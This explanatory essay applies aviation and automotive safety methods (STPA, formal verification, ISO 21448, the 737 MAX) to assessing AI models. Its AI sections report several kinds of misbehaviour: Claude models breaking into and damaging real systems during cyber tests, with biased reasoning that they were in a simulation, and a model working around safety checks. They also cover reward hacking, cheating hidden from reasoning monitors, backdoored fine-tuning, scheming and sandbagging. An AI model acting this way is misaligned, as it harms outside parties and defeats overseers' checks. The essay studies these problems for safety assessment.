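Fault-tree analysis also works back from an accident but looks mainly for combinations of failures. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports that STPA covers a wider range of scenarios, including those in which every part works but the parts interact unsafely. STPA does not calculate how likely a scenario is, so engineers still need other methods to decide whether a part is reliable enough.

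Lopes Rose (2024), a master's thesis by the same engineer who compared Boeing's documented and undocumented assumptions, applied STPA to the systems involved in the MAX crashes. It found that the method helped to test assumptions about pilots, uncover new ones, and assess whether the intended behaviour was safe. STPA could also handle circular causes, such as pilots' corrections that reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. But Lopes Rose already knew how the aircraft had crashed, and Leveson supervised the thesis.

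The FAA sponsored a broader evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Experts from the FAA, NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European and Brazilian regulators learned STPA and applied it to real systems. When asked at the end whether STPA would catch the MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025, *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*).

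Those percentages would fit 11, one and four people in a group of 16. Some of them had missed part of the MAX discussion because it ran longer than planned. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, so he was not a neutral organiser. In the survey, most of these specialists found the method persuasive, but that is weaker evidence than using it to find the flaw before a crash would have been.

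In a better test from the same project, the experts analysed an engine-control system that regulators had already approved. The system was meant to shut down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground, which might otherwise push the aircraft off the runway. The same command could be catastrophic in flight, so the experts looked for ways the software could wrongly treat the aircraft as being on the ground. They found several serious design flaws. In one, three systems could interact to shut down both engines if a pilot moved the thrust levers unusually quickly in certain conditions, even though nothing had failed.

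The experts learned only afterwards that the system had shut down both engines on real aircraft in 2016 and 2018. Nobody was hurt. In 2018 the aircraft had landed but was stuck on the runway, and maintenance staff could find no broken component. vanHoudt and Thomas report that the flaws behind both events exactly matched the experts' findings.

This is good evidence that STPA can find dangerous interactions that standard methods have missed. A full comparison would also need to count false alarms and the flaws STPA missed, across many systems that the organisers had not chosen. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the evaluation did not cover a full certification project and that STPA teams usually need an experienced facilitator. Still, if Boeing had applied the method well in 2016, it would have had a good chance of finding the problem, because the analysts would have had to consider MCAS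 and the pilots together.

### Would formal verification have prevented the crashes?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets a precisely stated requirement. Some people cite the MAX as a reason to use it more widely. Whether it would have prevented the crashes depends on what the engineers would have verified.

The MCAS code already met its detailed requirements, so verifying it against them would not have made the 737 MAX safer. Daniels (2020), in the mailing-list discussion *Correctness by Construction*, groups the MAX with an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993 and whose software also correctly implemented unsafe requirements.

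Others in the discussion disagreed about whether software tests could have exposed the problem. Morgan (2020) suggested that repeated tests or stress tests might have done so. Ferrell (2020) thought this unlikely if engineers tested the software in isolation, because the problem also involved a faulty vane and pilots whose actions reset MCAS. Morgan replied that a well-designed stress test could have simulated a faulty vane.

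Morgan is right that such a test was possible. It would have shown MCAS giving one command after another, as the specification required. A tester would have needed a requirement limiting the total movement, or a realistic simulation of the pilots, to recognise the result as dangerous.

Engineers could instead have used formal methods on the requirements themselves. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) argues for much wider use of formal verification. It says that MCAS "performed as designed" and claims only that, in a stronger safety culture, formal methods could have helped engineers specify and verify backup sensors, responses to failures and the interface with pilots.

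Engineers could have run some of these checks without foreseeing the crashes. For example, one check could have required that the same pilot action always have the same effect when the cockpit looks the same. The MAX violated this rule, because pulling back on the column stopped most automatic nose-down trim but did not stop MCAS. A model of the trim system could have revealed the inconsistency even if no one had thought of a faulty angle-of-attack vane.

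The purpose of MCAS would have been much harder to formalise. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the previous 737 to a pilot. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) argues that this requirement may be too far from anything computer science can currently express. It finds no evidence that engineers could have derived the right software from such a requirement just by following a traditional process such as DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

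Formal verification also would not have corrected the false belief that pilots would rebalance the aircraft after every command. Boeing's engineers could have put that assumption into a mathematical model and validly proved that the stabilizer always stayed within safe limits, but the aircraft would have been just as dangerous.

Formal verification would therefore not necessarily have prevented the crashes, but it could have made them less likely. A proof has to state its assumptions, whereas the FAA received Boeing's hazard rankings without the assumptions behind them. An FAA engineer who read "pilots always rebalance the aircraft fully" in a list of premises could have asked Boeing for evidence.

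## What does testing an AI model property by property show and miss?

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish its test results, sorted by property, in a document called a system card. These results can all be accurate even if the tests miss how the properties affect one another or how the model behaves in untested conditions.

### What a system card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity than Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted people and organisations. The table gives some of the results for Mythos 5.1.

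| Property | How Anthropic tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons | Expert trials and automated tests | The model may have this ability, so Anthropic applies safeguards |
| Ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Expert trials and two biological modelling tasks | Judged not to have it, "with some uncertainty" |
| Refusing harmful requests | Single requests and longer conversations | Somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single requests |
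| Resisting instructions hidden in material it reads | An outside benchmark | Anthropic's most robust model so far |
| Honesty under pressure | Instructions to assert claims it knows are false | Went along with them more often than recent Claude models |
| Harmful tendencies | An automated audit of its behaviour | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 |
| Ability to act covertly | Secret side tasks during other work | Among the most capable models Anthropic has tested |

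Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a similar structure, with separate assessments of weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, safeguards against misuse, loss of control and alignment. It also contains a "holistic" assessment of loss of control that lists key assumptions.

The results in a system card do not all come from the same version of a model. A model that refuses to discuss weapons will score badly on a test of what it knows about them, so Anthropic ran many of its weapons tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards that make it refuse. This is a sensible way to estimate what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals, but customers use a different version.

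Refusals also depend on the product the model runs in. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where the company adds safety instructions to the conversation. A business that builds its own product without such instructions should expect the weaker result.

### Who decides whether to release a model?

Turning these results into a decision takes judgement. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and experts in using language models planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, while the biologists on the other three were all general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

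That suggests the model can replace some specialist knowledge. But other testers found that it rarely had new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. No expert has yet rated any Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though a different panel could reasonably have been less sure given the same evidence.

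Anthropic's overall judgement of risk can worsen when a test score improves. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in the automated audit, yet the company raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It was less certain because it had recently discovered that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

The company that builds a model decides whether to release it. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, although outside testers contributed. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling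 Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how the company selects those reviewers and what access they get.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a regulator to approve any general-purpose model before release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore acts more like NHTSA, which can investigate cars already on the road, than like the FAA, which had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it.

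Whoever decides whether to release a model has to understand the safety evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a system card may no longer show that anyone understands this evidence, because companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write such documents. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain and challenge the argument for release, but have not yet tried these tests in practice.

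### Ten thousand tests and a billion requests

Suppose an assessor gives a model 10,000 representative requests and gets no harmful answers. By the same rule of three that carmakers use for road tests, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000. If the model handles a billion requests a day, that allows up to

0.0003 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000

harmful answers a day.

The true number could be much lower, or even zero, but the test could easily miss a large problem. A model that gives one harmful answer per 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of giving none in 10,000 tests. At a billion requests a day, it would give 10,000 harmful answers daily.

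To bring the upper bound down to ten a day, the assessor would need 300 million tests without a harmful answer. Computers can generate and run that many, but a person or an automatic grader must also judge the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have 30,000 false alarms to check.

Assessors can reduce the number of tests they need by concentrating on requests about dangerous subjects. If only one request in 1,000 is about such a subject, a billion requests a day include a million dangerous ones. Ten thousand tests drawn from that group, with no harmful answers, would support an upper limit of about 300 harmful answers a day. As with a carmaker's simulated road signs, the saving depends on knowing how common the dangerous requests are. The assessor must also be right that the other 999 in 1,000 are harmless.

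The calculation does not work when people are trying to defeat the safeguards. Someone who finds a wording that gets a harmful answer can reuse and share it, so the average rate over past requests is a poor guide to what will happen next. Companies therefore also pay people to search for such wordings. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards. This is useful, but it is the outcome of a search and can't be turned into a rate.

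The importance of a low rate also depends on how much harm each event could do. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still be nearly 100 in every million. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, so most would probably do little damage, but even one might cause serious harm if the model were an agent with access to important systems.

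### A safety case for scheming

A safety case can connect separate test results to a claim about harm. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one on scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend) and applied it to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case that took about four person-months.

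DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it was misaligned. Two smaller claims supported it:

1. To cause severe harm there, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

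DeepMind based the requirement for stealth on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to succeed. The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities was its poor results on tests designed to measure them.

The argument does not require DeepMind to show that the model has good aims, which would be much harder. DeepMind limited the case to use inside the company and to the model's immediate successors within four months. It called the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and it listed several objections that could undermine the argument.

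Barrett and colleagues also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment as 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers, but DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. Instructions, memory and tools can each give a model more information about its situation than it would have during a short test.

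The reviewers also looked for cases in which people caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss does not.

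A deliberate change that looks like an honest mistake might get past ordinary checks as these accidents did, although DeepMind could reply that none of them was sabotage. A saboteur would still need to know which change would do damage, so the example weakens the requirement for stealth more than the requirement for situational awareness.

If a model can cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, showing that it lacks such stealth doesn't help, and the safety case rests entirely on its lack of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that models did not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour the tests measured. They judged that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the models would lack basic situational awareness in real use.

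The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. The case is unusually clear for a research paper, and the reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

### When training changes more than one property

Separate scores are most useful if changing one property doesn't affect the others. Betley and colleagues report an exception in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans or giving dangerous advice. It did this in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, while the original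 model never did.

In a comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for teaching a computer-security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the misalignment depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code as well as the code itself.

Ordinary tests could miss the change. The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a refusal test would have revealed little. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and it would have seemed normal to an assessor who did not know the phrase.

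Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with smaller models and with different training material, such as bad medical advice. It can also come from reward hacking, a more common problem in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked. In one experiment, researchers gave a model documents about such tricks and then trained it on a company's real programming exercises. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got worse on all six of their measures of misalignment.

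In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on cheating that did only minor harm. The model then cheated successfully 78% of the time on tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28% before. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, so the increase may be smaller on other tasks.

A training run at Google shows that an improvement in one measure can hide a decline in another. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. In this run, a penalty for cheating also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But the features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from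 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the amount of cheating, then for every 100 cheating solutions at the start there were about 126 at the end. Of these, the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who looked only for words about cheating would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the score, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it for any product, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

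### Tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it found the fourth in August.

In each test, the model had to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was connected to the internet because of a configuration error. None of the instructions listed the computers the model was allowed to attack.

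| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one to enter a security company's database. | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised this was wrong |
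| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this incident as closely |

The false statement about internet access was the testers' mistake. It explains how the models could reach real systems, and partly why the models treated those systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, but it withdrew that interpretation after further experiments.

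The false statement does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it had good evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence in front of them. As the evidence became clearer, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise it as real.

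Anthropic concluded that the models had two problems beyond the false information. They interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 seems more to have misunderstood what it was permitted to do, since it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model stopped by itself during the incident, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of it.

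A separate incident suggests that the configuration error was not the only problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to conceal their actions or had goals beyond the exercise. It also believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is probably true, just as neither 737 MAX would have crashed with a working vane. But sensors and network settings do fail, so it matters how the software behaves when they do. METR is investigating the incidents independently, which should check Anthropic's account of its own models.

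Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. The company had already seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it had not tested them in this combination. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and no solution within the permitted targets.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Such a monitor could do well in a test with honest reasoning and still fail when a model's reasoning is biased. The filters that Anthropic ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents the company studied closely, but it had removed such filters to test the models' abilities.

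### The case for narrow claims

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a good argument for testing narrow properties, because once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could measure the problem and compare models. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

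Narrow claims are also easier to refute. Barrett and colleagues could cite the CrowdStrike failure because DeepMind had specified which abilities it thought a model would need. If DeepMind had claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, they would have had much less to examine. Outsiders can test Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a rare weapons expert because the company describes what a team would have to achieve with the model to disprove the claim.

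Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness" claim. Shared tests and definitions would help.

The strongest narrow claims are about abilities that a model lacks. If a harm requires an ability the model doesn't have, the model cannot cause that harm, whatever its aims and however someone words a request. Such a claim can also remain true despite some of the interactions that make other test results unreliable, because training that makes a model more willing to do harm does not necessarily make it more able to.

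But a missing ability rules out a harm only if the harm requires that ability, and the test must bring out the best the model can do. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) claimed that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but admitted that it lacked high confidence in how well it had drawn out those abilities. A model might also underperform deliberately, and Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for not ruling this out. Finally, a claim that a model lacks an ability holds only while nothing in the deployment supplies it. A model that can't remember earlier conversations may be able to once a business connects it to a database.

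These claims also stop being true as models improve. DeepMind's argument depends on models lacking some abilities that developers want to improve, including planning and understanding their surroundings. Anthropic can no longer rely on its most capable models being unable to help with known chemical and biological weapons, because it now treats them as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. It relies instead on filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. An assessor then has to examine how well these safeguards work together, which testing the model alone cannot show.

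## Which lessons carry over to certifying AI models?

ISO 21448 and the 737 MAX suggest six lessons for people who assess AI models. They should look for triggering conditions as well as faults, test their assumptions about human operators under realistic conditions, and reassess any function that gains authority. One party should answer for the whole system, someone should monitor it in use, and the assessors should be independent and well informed. A worked example helps show which of these lessons apply to AI models unchanged, which need changes, and which fail.

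### A coding agent with four good results

Suppose an online pharmacy buys a coding agent, a program that uses a general-purpose AI model to write and change software. The pharmacy checks four properties before its programmers use the agent.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuses to write malicious software | 99% of requests |
| Ignores instructions hidden in the files it reads | 99% of hidden instructions |
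| Writes code without serious security flaws | 99.9% of changes |
| Reports truthfully whether its code passed the tests | 99.5% of tasks |

At first the agent can only read the pharmacy's code and propose changes, and a programmer reviews each proposal before it reaches the website. Six months later the pharmacy also lets the agent browse the web, read customer records to investigate complaints, and publish small changes by itself. The model is the same, and the four tests would give the same results.

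### Looking for triggering conditions

An engineer following ISO 21448 would ask what circumstances could make the agent do harm while working normally. One might be a task it cannot finish within its permissions. Some Claude models broke into outside systems in that situation. Another might be a customer complaint that happens to be worded like an instruction.

This lesson applies with changes. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and carmakers can treat them separately because people rarely put up road signs to fool a radar. But the agent reads text that anyone can write. A colleague's careless note about deleting old records and an attacker's hidden command may expose the same weakness, so the pharmacy should search for both together.

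It is also harder to tell a fault from a functional insufficiency in an AI model. If the agent deletes records after reading the note, it may have malfunctioned, or it may have done what "follow the programmers' instructions" requires. The pharmacy can add the note to its list of dangerous situations without deciding which happened.

### Testing the people who check the work

The pharmacy relies on programmers to catch the agent's mistakes, much as Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS. The pharmacy could test the programmers by planting flaws in ordinary changes and counting how many they find. But even programmers who find nine in ten may do much worse when a hidden instruction makes the agent insert a flaw, because the same instruction can make it write a reassuring explanation of the flaw. Similarly, a bad vane both triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that distracted the pilots.

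Explanations can mislead reviewers even without an attacker. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* modelled a coding agent inside a generic AI company, where the reviewer receives the agent's code and its explanation together. The reviewer then tends to check that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. The paper predicts that this would affect careful reviewers too, but its analysis is based on public documents and did not include observing reviewers.

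The pharmacy could measure the effect by planting flawed code with persuasive explanations in a normal day's work and showing half of the reviewers the code before the explanation. If those reviewers found many more of the flaws, the pharmacy would know to show every reviewer the code first.

This lesson carries over almost unchanged, because the pharmacy can test its programmers without understanding how the model works. Kroll and colleagues give another reason to test them, which is that organisations often make a person responsible for catching a machine's errors without providing the information or control to do so. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame.

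### Giving a function more authority

The new powers change the risk even though the model is the same. The table uses invented numbers for hidden malicious instructions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions the agent meets | 5 a year | 500 a year, mostly on web pages |
| Share it follows | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the resulting actions that a programmer stops | 90% | None, because nobody reviews them |
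| Harmful actions | One in 200 years | 5 a year |

Harmful actions become a thousand times more frequent while the test result stays at 99%. Each harmful action can also do more damage, because the agent can now read people's prescriptions and send them out through the browser. Boeing made a comparable change when it strengthened MCAS and extended it to low speeds.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that each change to MCAS was judged acceptable. They compare this with the years before the *Challenger* disaster, when NASA treated each safe flight as evidence that damaged seals were tolerable. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it took six months without incident as evidence that the agent's new powers were safe, because the agent could not browse or publish during those months. Shaw warns that successful products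 tend to accumulate responsibilities, and argues that people should require more confidence as automation increases and failures become more serious.

This lesson applies directly, and it is easier to apply to software than to an aircraft. The pharmacy can set up its permission system so that nobody can add a tool without a signed assessment. That assessment should cover all three powers together, since the browser and the customer records are far more dangerous in combination. Switching to a new model should also require a signed assessment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its monitors remain calibrated for the old model.

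### Who answers for the whole system?

Nobody assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. An obvious remedy, making one party responsible for the whole, is harder to apply to the pharmacy's agent because three companies share the work. One trained the model, another built the agent around it, and the pharmacy chose its permissions. Only the pharmacy knows that the agent can read prescriptions, and only the model's developer knows how the model was trained.

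*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that assessors should concentrate on the deployed system. It says engineers should pursue the safe use of AI and give up trying to make the AI itself safe, because nobody understands how a large model works well enough to guarantee its behaviour. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted part and putting independent checks around it. At the pharmacy, a simple program could block any outgoing message that contains a prescription, whatever the model does.

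Such checks could also help make up for mediocre test results. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. A model that ignores 99% of hidden instructions is nowhere near that standard. If an independent filter stopped all but one in 10,000 of the resulting leaks, the combination would be much closer.

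The approach is weaker where nobody can write a simple check. A program can recognise a prescription number, but it may miss a subtle flaw in code. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correct work by a general-purpose agent is hard to specify, and that the checker may have to be another AI model. Two models with similar training might overlook the same flaw. In an earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby take a milder position, granting that work on making the model itself trustworthy also has merit.

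Kroll and colleagues hold that model scores cannot establish safety by themselves. They describe Boeing arguing to regulators that the success of MCAS on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety on the MAX, even though the two versions of MCAS differed. Similarly, a model's good record in a chat service does not establish that it can safely change a pharmacy's live website.

A general-purpose model can be used in many different systems, so its developer can vouch only for the model. The model's scores therefore can't serve as approval for every use. When the developer uses the model in its own offices, it also controls the surrounding system, so it no longer has this reason to vouch only for the model.

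Testing the model alone is still useful for some dangers. If a model can help people make a weapon, almost every product built on it may carry that risk. The developer is best placed to reduce it, and thousands of customers should not each have to discover the problem.

The lesson about a single responsible party therefore does not carry over to certifying a general-purpose model, because nobody can take responsibility for systems that have not been built yet. It does apply to each deployment, so the pharmacy can take responsibility for its own agent if its suppliers give it enough information.

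### Component safety cases

A component safety case could provide that information. In their study of how decision-makers understand safety evidence, Barrett and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case on scheming this way. They imagined that RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people, wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered only severe harm (above $1 billion, on the researchers' reading), while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Nobody had resolved the objections to it, either. DeepMind had presented it as a case about what the model could not do, but the researchers concluded that it depended on Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model.

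The team spent 12 weeks on the project and built a new case for RobotCorp, a fictional company. They could not justify general use of the agent, so they restricted it to product development and added controls on the code it produced and the robots that ran it. They still could not support deployment, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls. Their list of 18 objections included the possibility that the agent would act faster than anyone could stop it. The exercise shows how hard such a case is to make, but it cannot show how well a finished one would work, because neither the company nor its controls exist.

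The researchers want AI developers to supply component safety cases, as makers of parts for cars, railways and industrial machinery already do. Each safety case would state the conditions of use, the known ways the model can fail and the exact version tested. The conditions of use for the pharmacy's agent might look like this.

| What the supplier states | What the pharmacy must do |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored 99% of instructions hidden in code files. Nobody tested web pages. | Keep the browser off, or run its own tests |
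| A programmer reviewed every change during the trials | Keep that review, or justify removing it |
| The results apply to one version of the model, with the standard instructions | Block automatic updates until it has repeated the tests |

This would have shown the pharmacy that two of its three new powers went beyond the evidence. The last row matters because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and the documents it can retrieve, and the supplier may make updates that the customer can't control.

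Suppliers can also use conditions of use to avoid responsibility. A supplier could write "a competent person must check all output" and leave the pharmacy with the hardest problem. An assessor should therefore ask whether ordinary customers can meet each condition, and whether anyone has tested this.

### Language models in cars

Carmakers face the same division of knowledge when they put a general-purpose language model in a vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested Talk2Drive, an experimental system that lets a driver control a car by voice. One program transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses an action, and the system turns that action into a command for the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models in a laboratory.

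| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17 seconds | 105 seconds |

A car at 100 km/h covers about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and nearly 3 km in 105 seconds. Slow responses are a performance limit of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Newer or smaller models may be faster, so these times are a poor guide to what is possible now.

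Another result is less likely to become outdated. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with that request. Assessors usually count refusals as a safety feature, but in this system a refusal could cause a crash. Scoring the model's refusals on its own could not have shown whether refusing was safe. The experiment found only one refusal in 30 commands to an old model, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

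ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles, covers this kind of problem under value alignment, which it defines partly as agreement with "the expected human intent of the system". Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on value alignment. The suggested methods include adversarial testing, robustness testing, reward modelling (training a model using judgements of its answers) and writing down the intended values.

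A carmaker can run the tests itself. It can also put the intended values into the model's instructions, though Feakins and colleagues say this is untested in safety-critical settings. Reward modelling is expensive and mostly available to the model's developer. Carmakers used to be able to require suitable development practices for a specialised AI component, from data collection to testing, but they have little such control over a general-purpose model they buy. A carmaker can use ISO/PAS 8800 to work out what evidence to look for, but may be unable to obtain it.

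### STPA for frontier AI

Whoever is responsible for a deployment needs a method for finding its hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. For example, security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the agent if research managers objected.

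The sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. To show how much work the method takes, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is evidence that the method can take a manageable amount of work, but not that it prevents harm from AI.

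*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combined STPA with two related methods, one of which looks for gaps in published plans. It examined AI companies' safety frameworks and other public documents and found four kinds of action with no named person or team to carry them out. These included pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use but no one who could reduce it. A company may have such people without saying so publicly. The pharmacy can easily check this for its own agent by asking who could revoke its browser access at two in the morning.

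*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce, covering where data may go and the order in which an agent may use its tools. The pharmacy might bar an agent that has opened a customer's record from using the browser until it starts a new session with an empty memory. The rule would work even if the agent had followed a hidden instruction.

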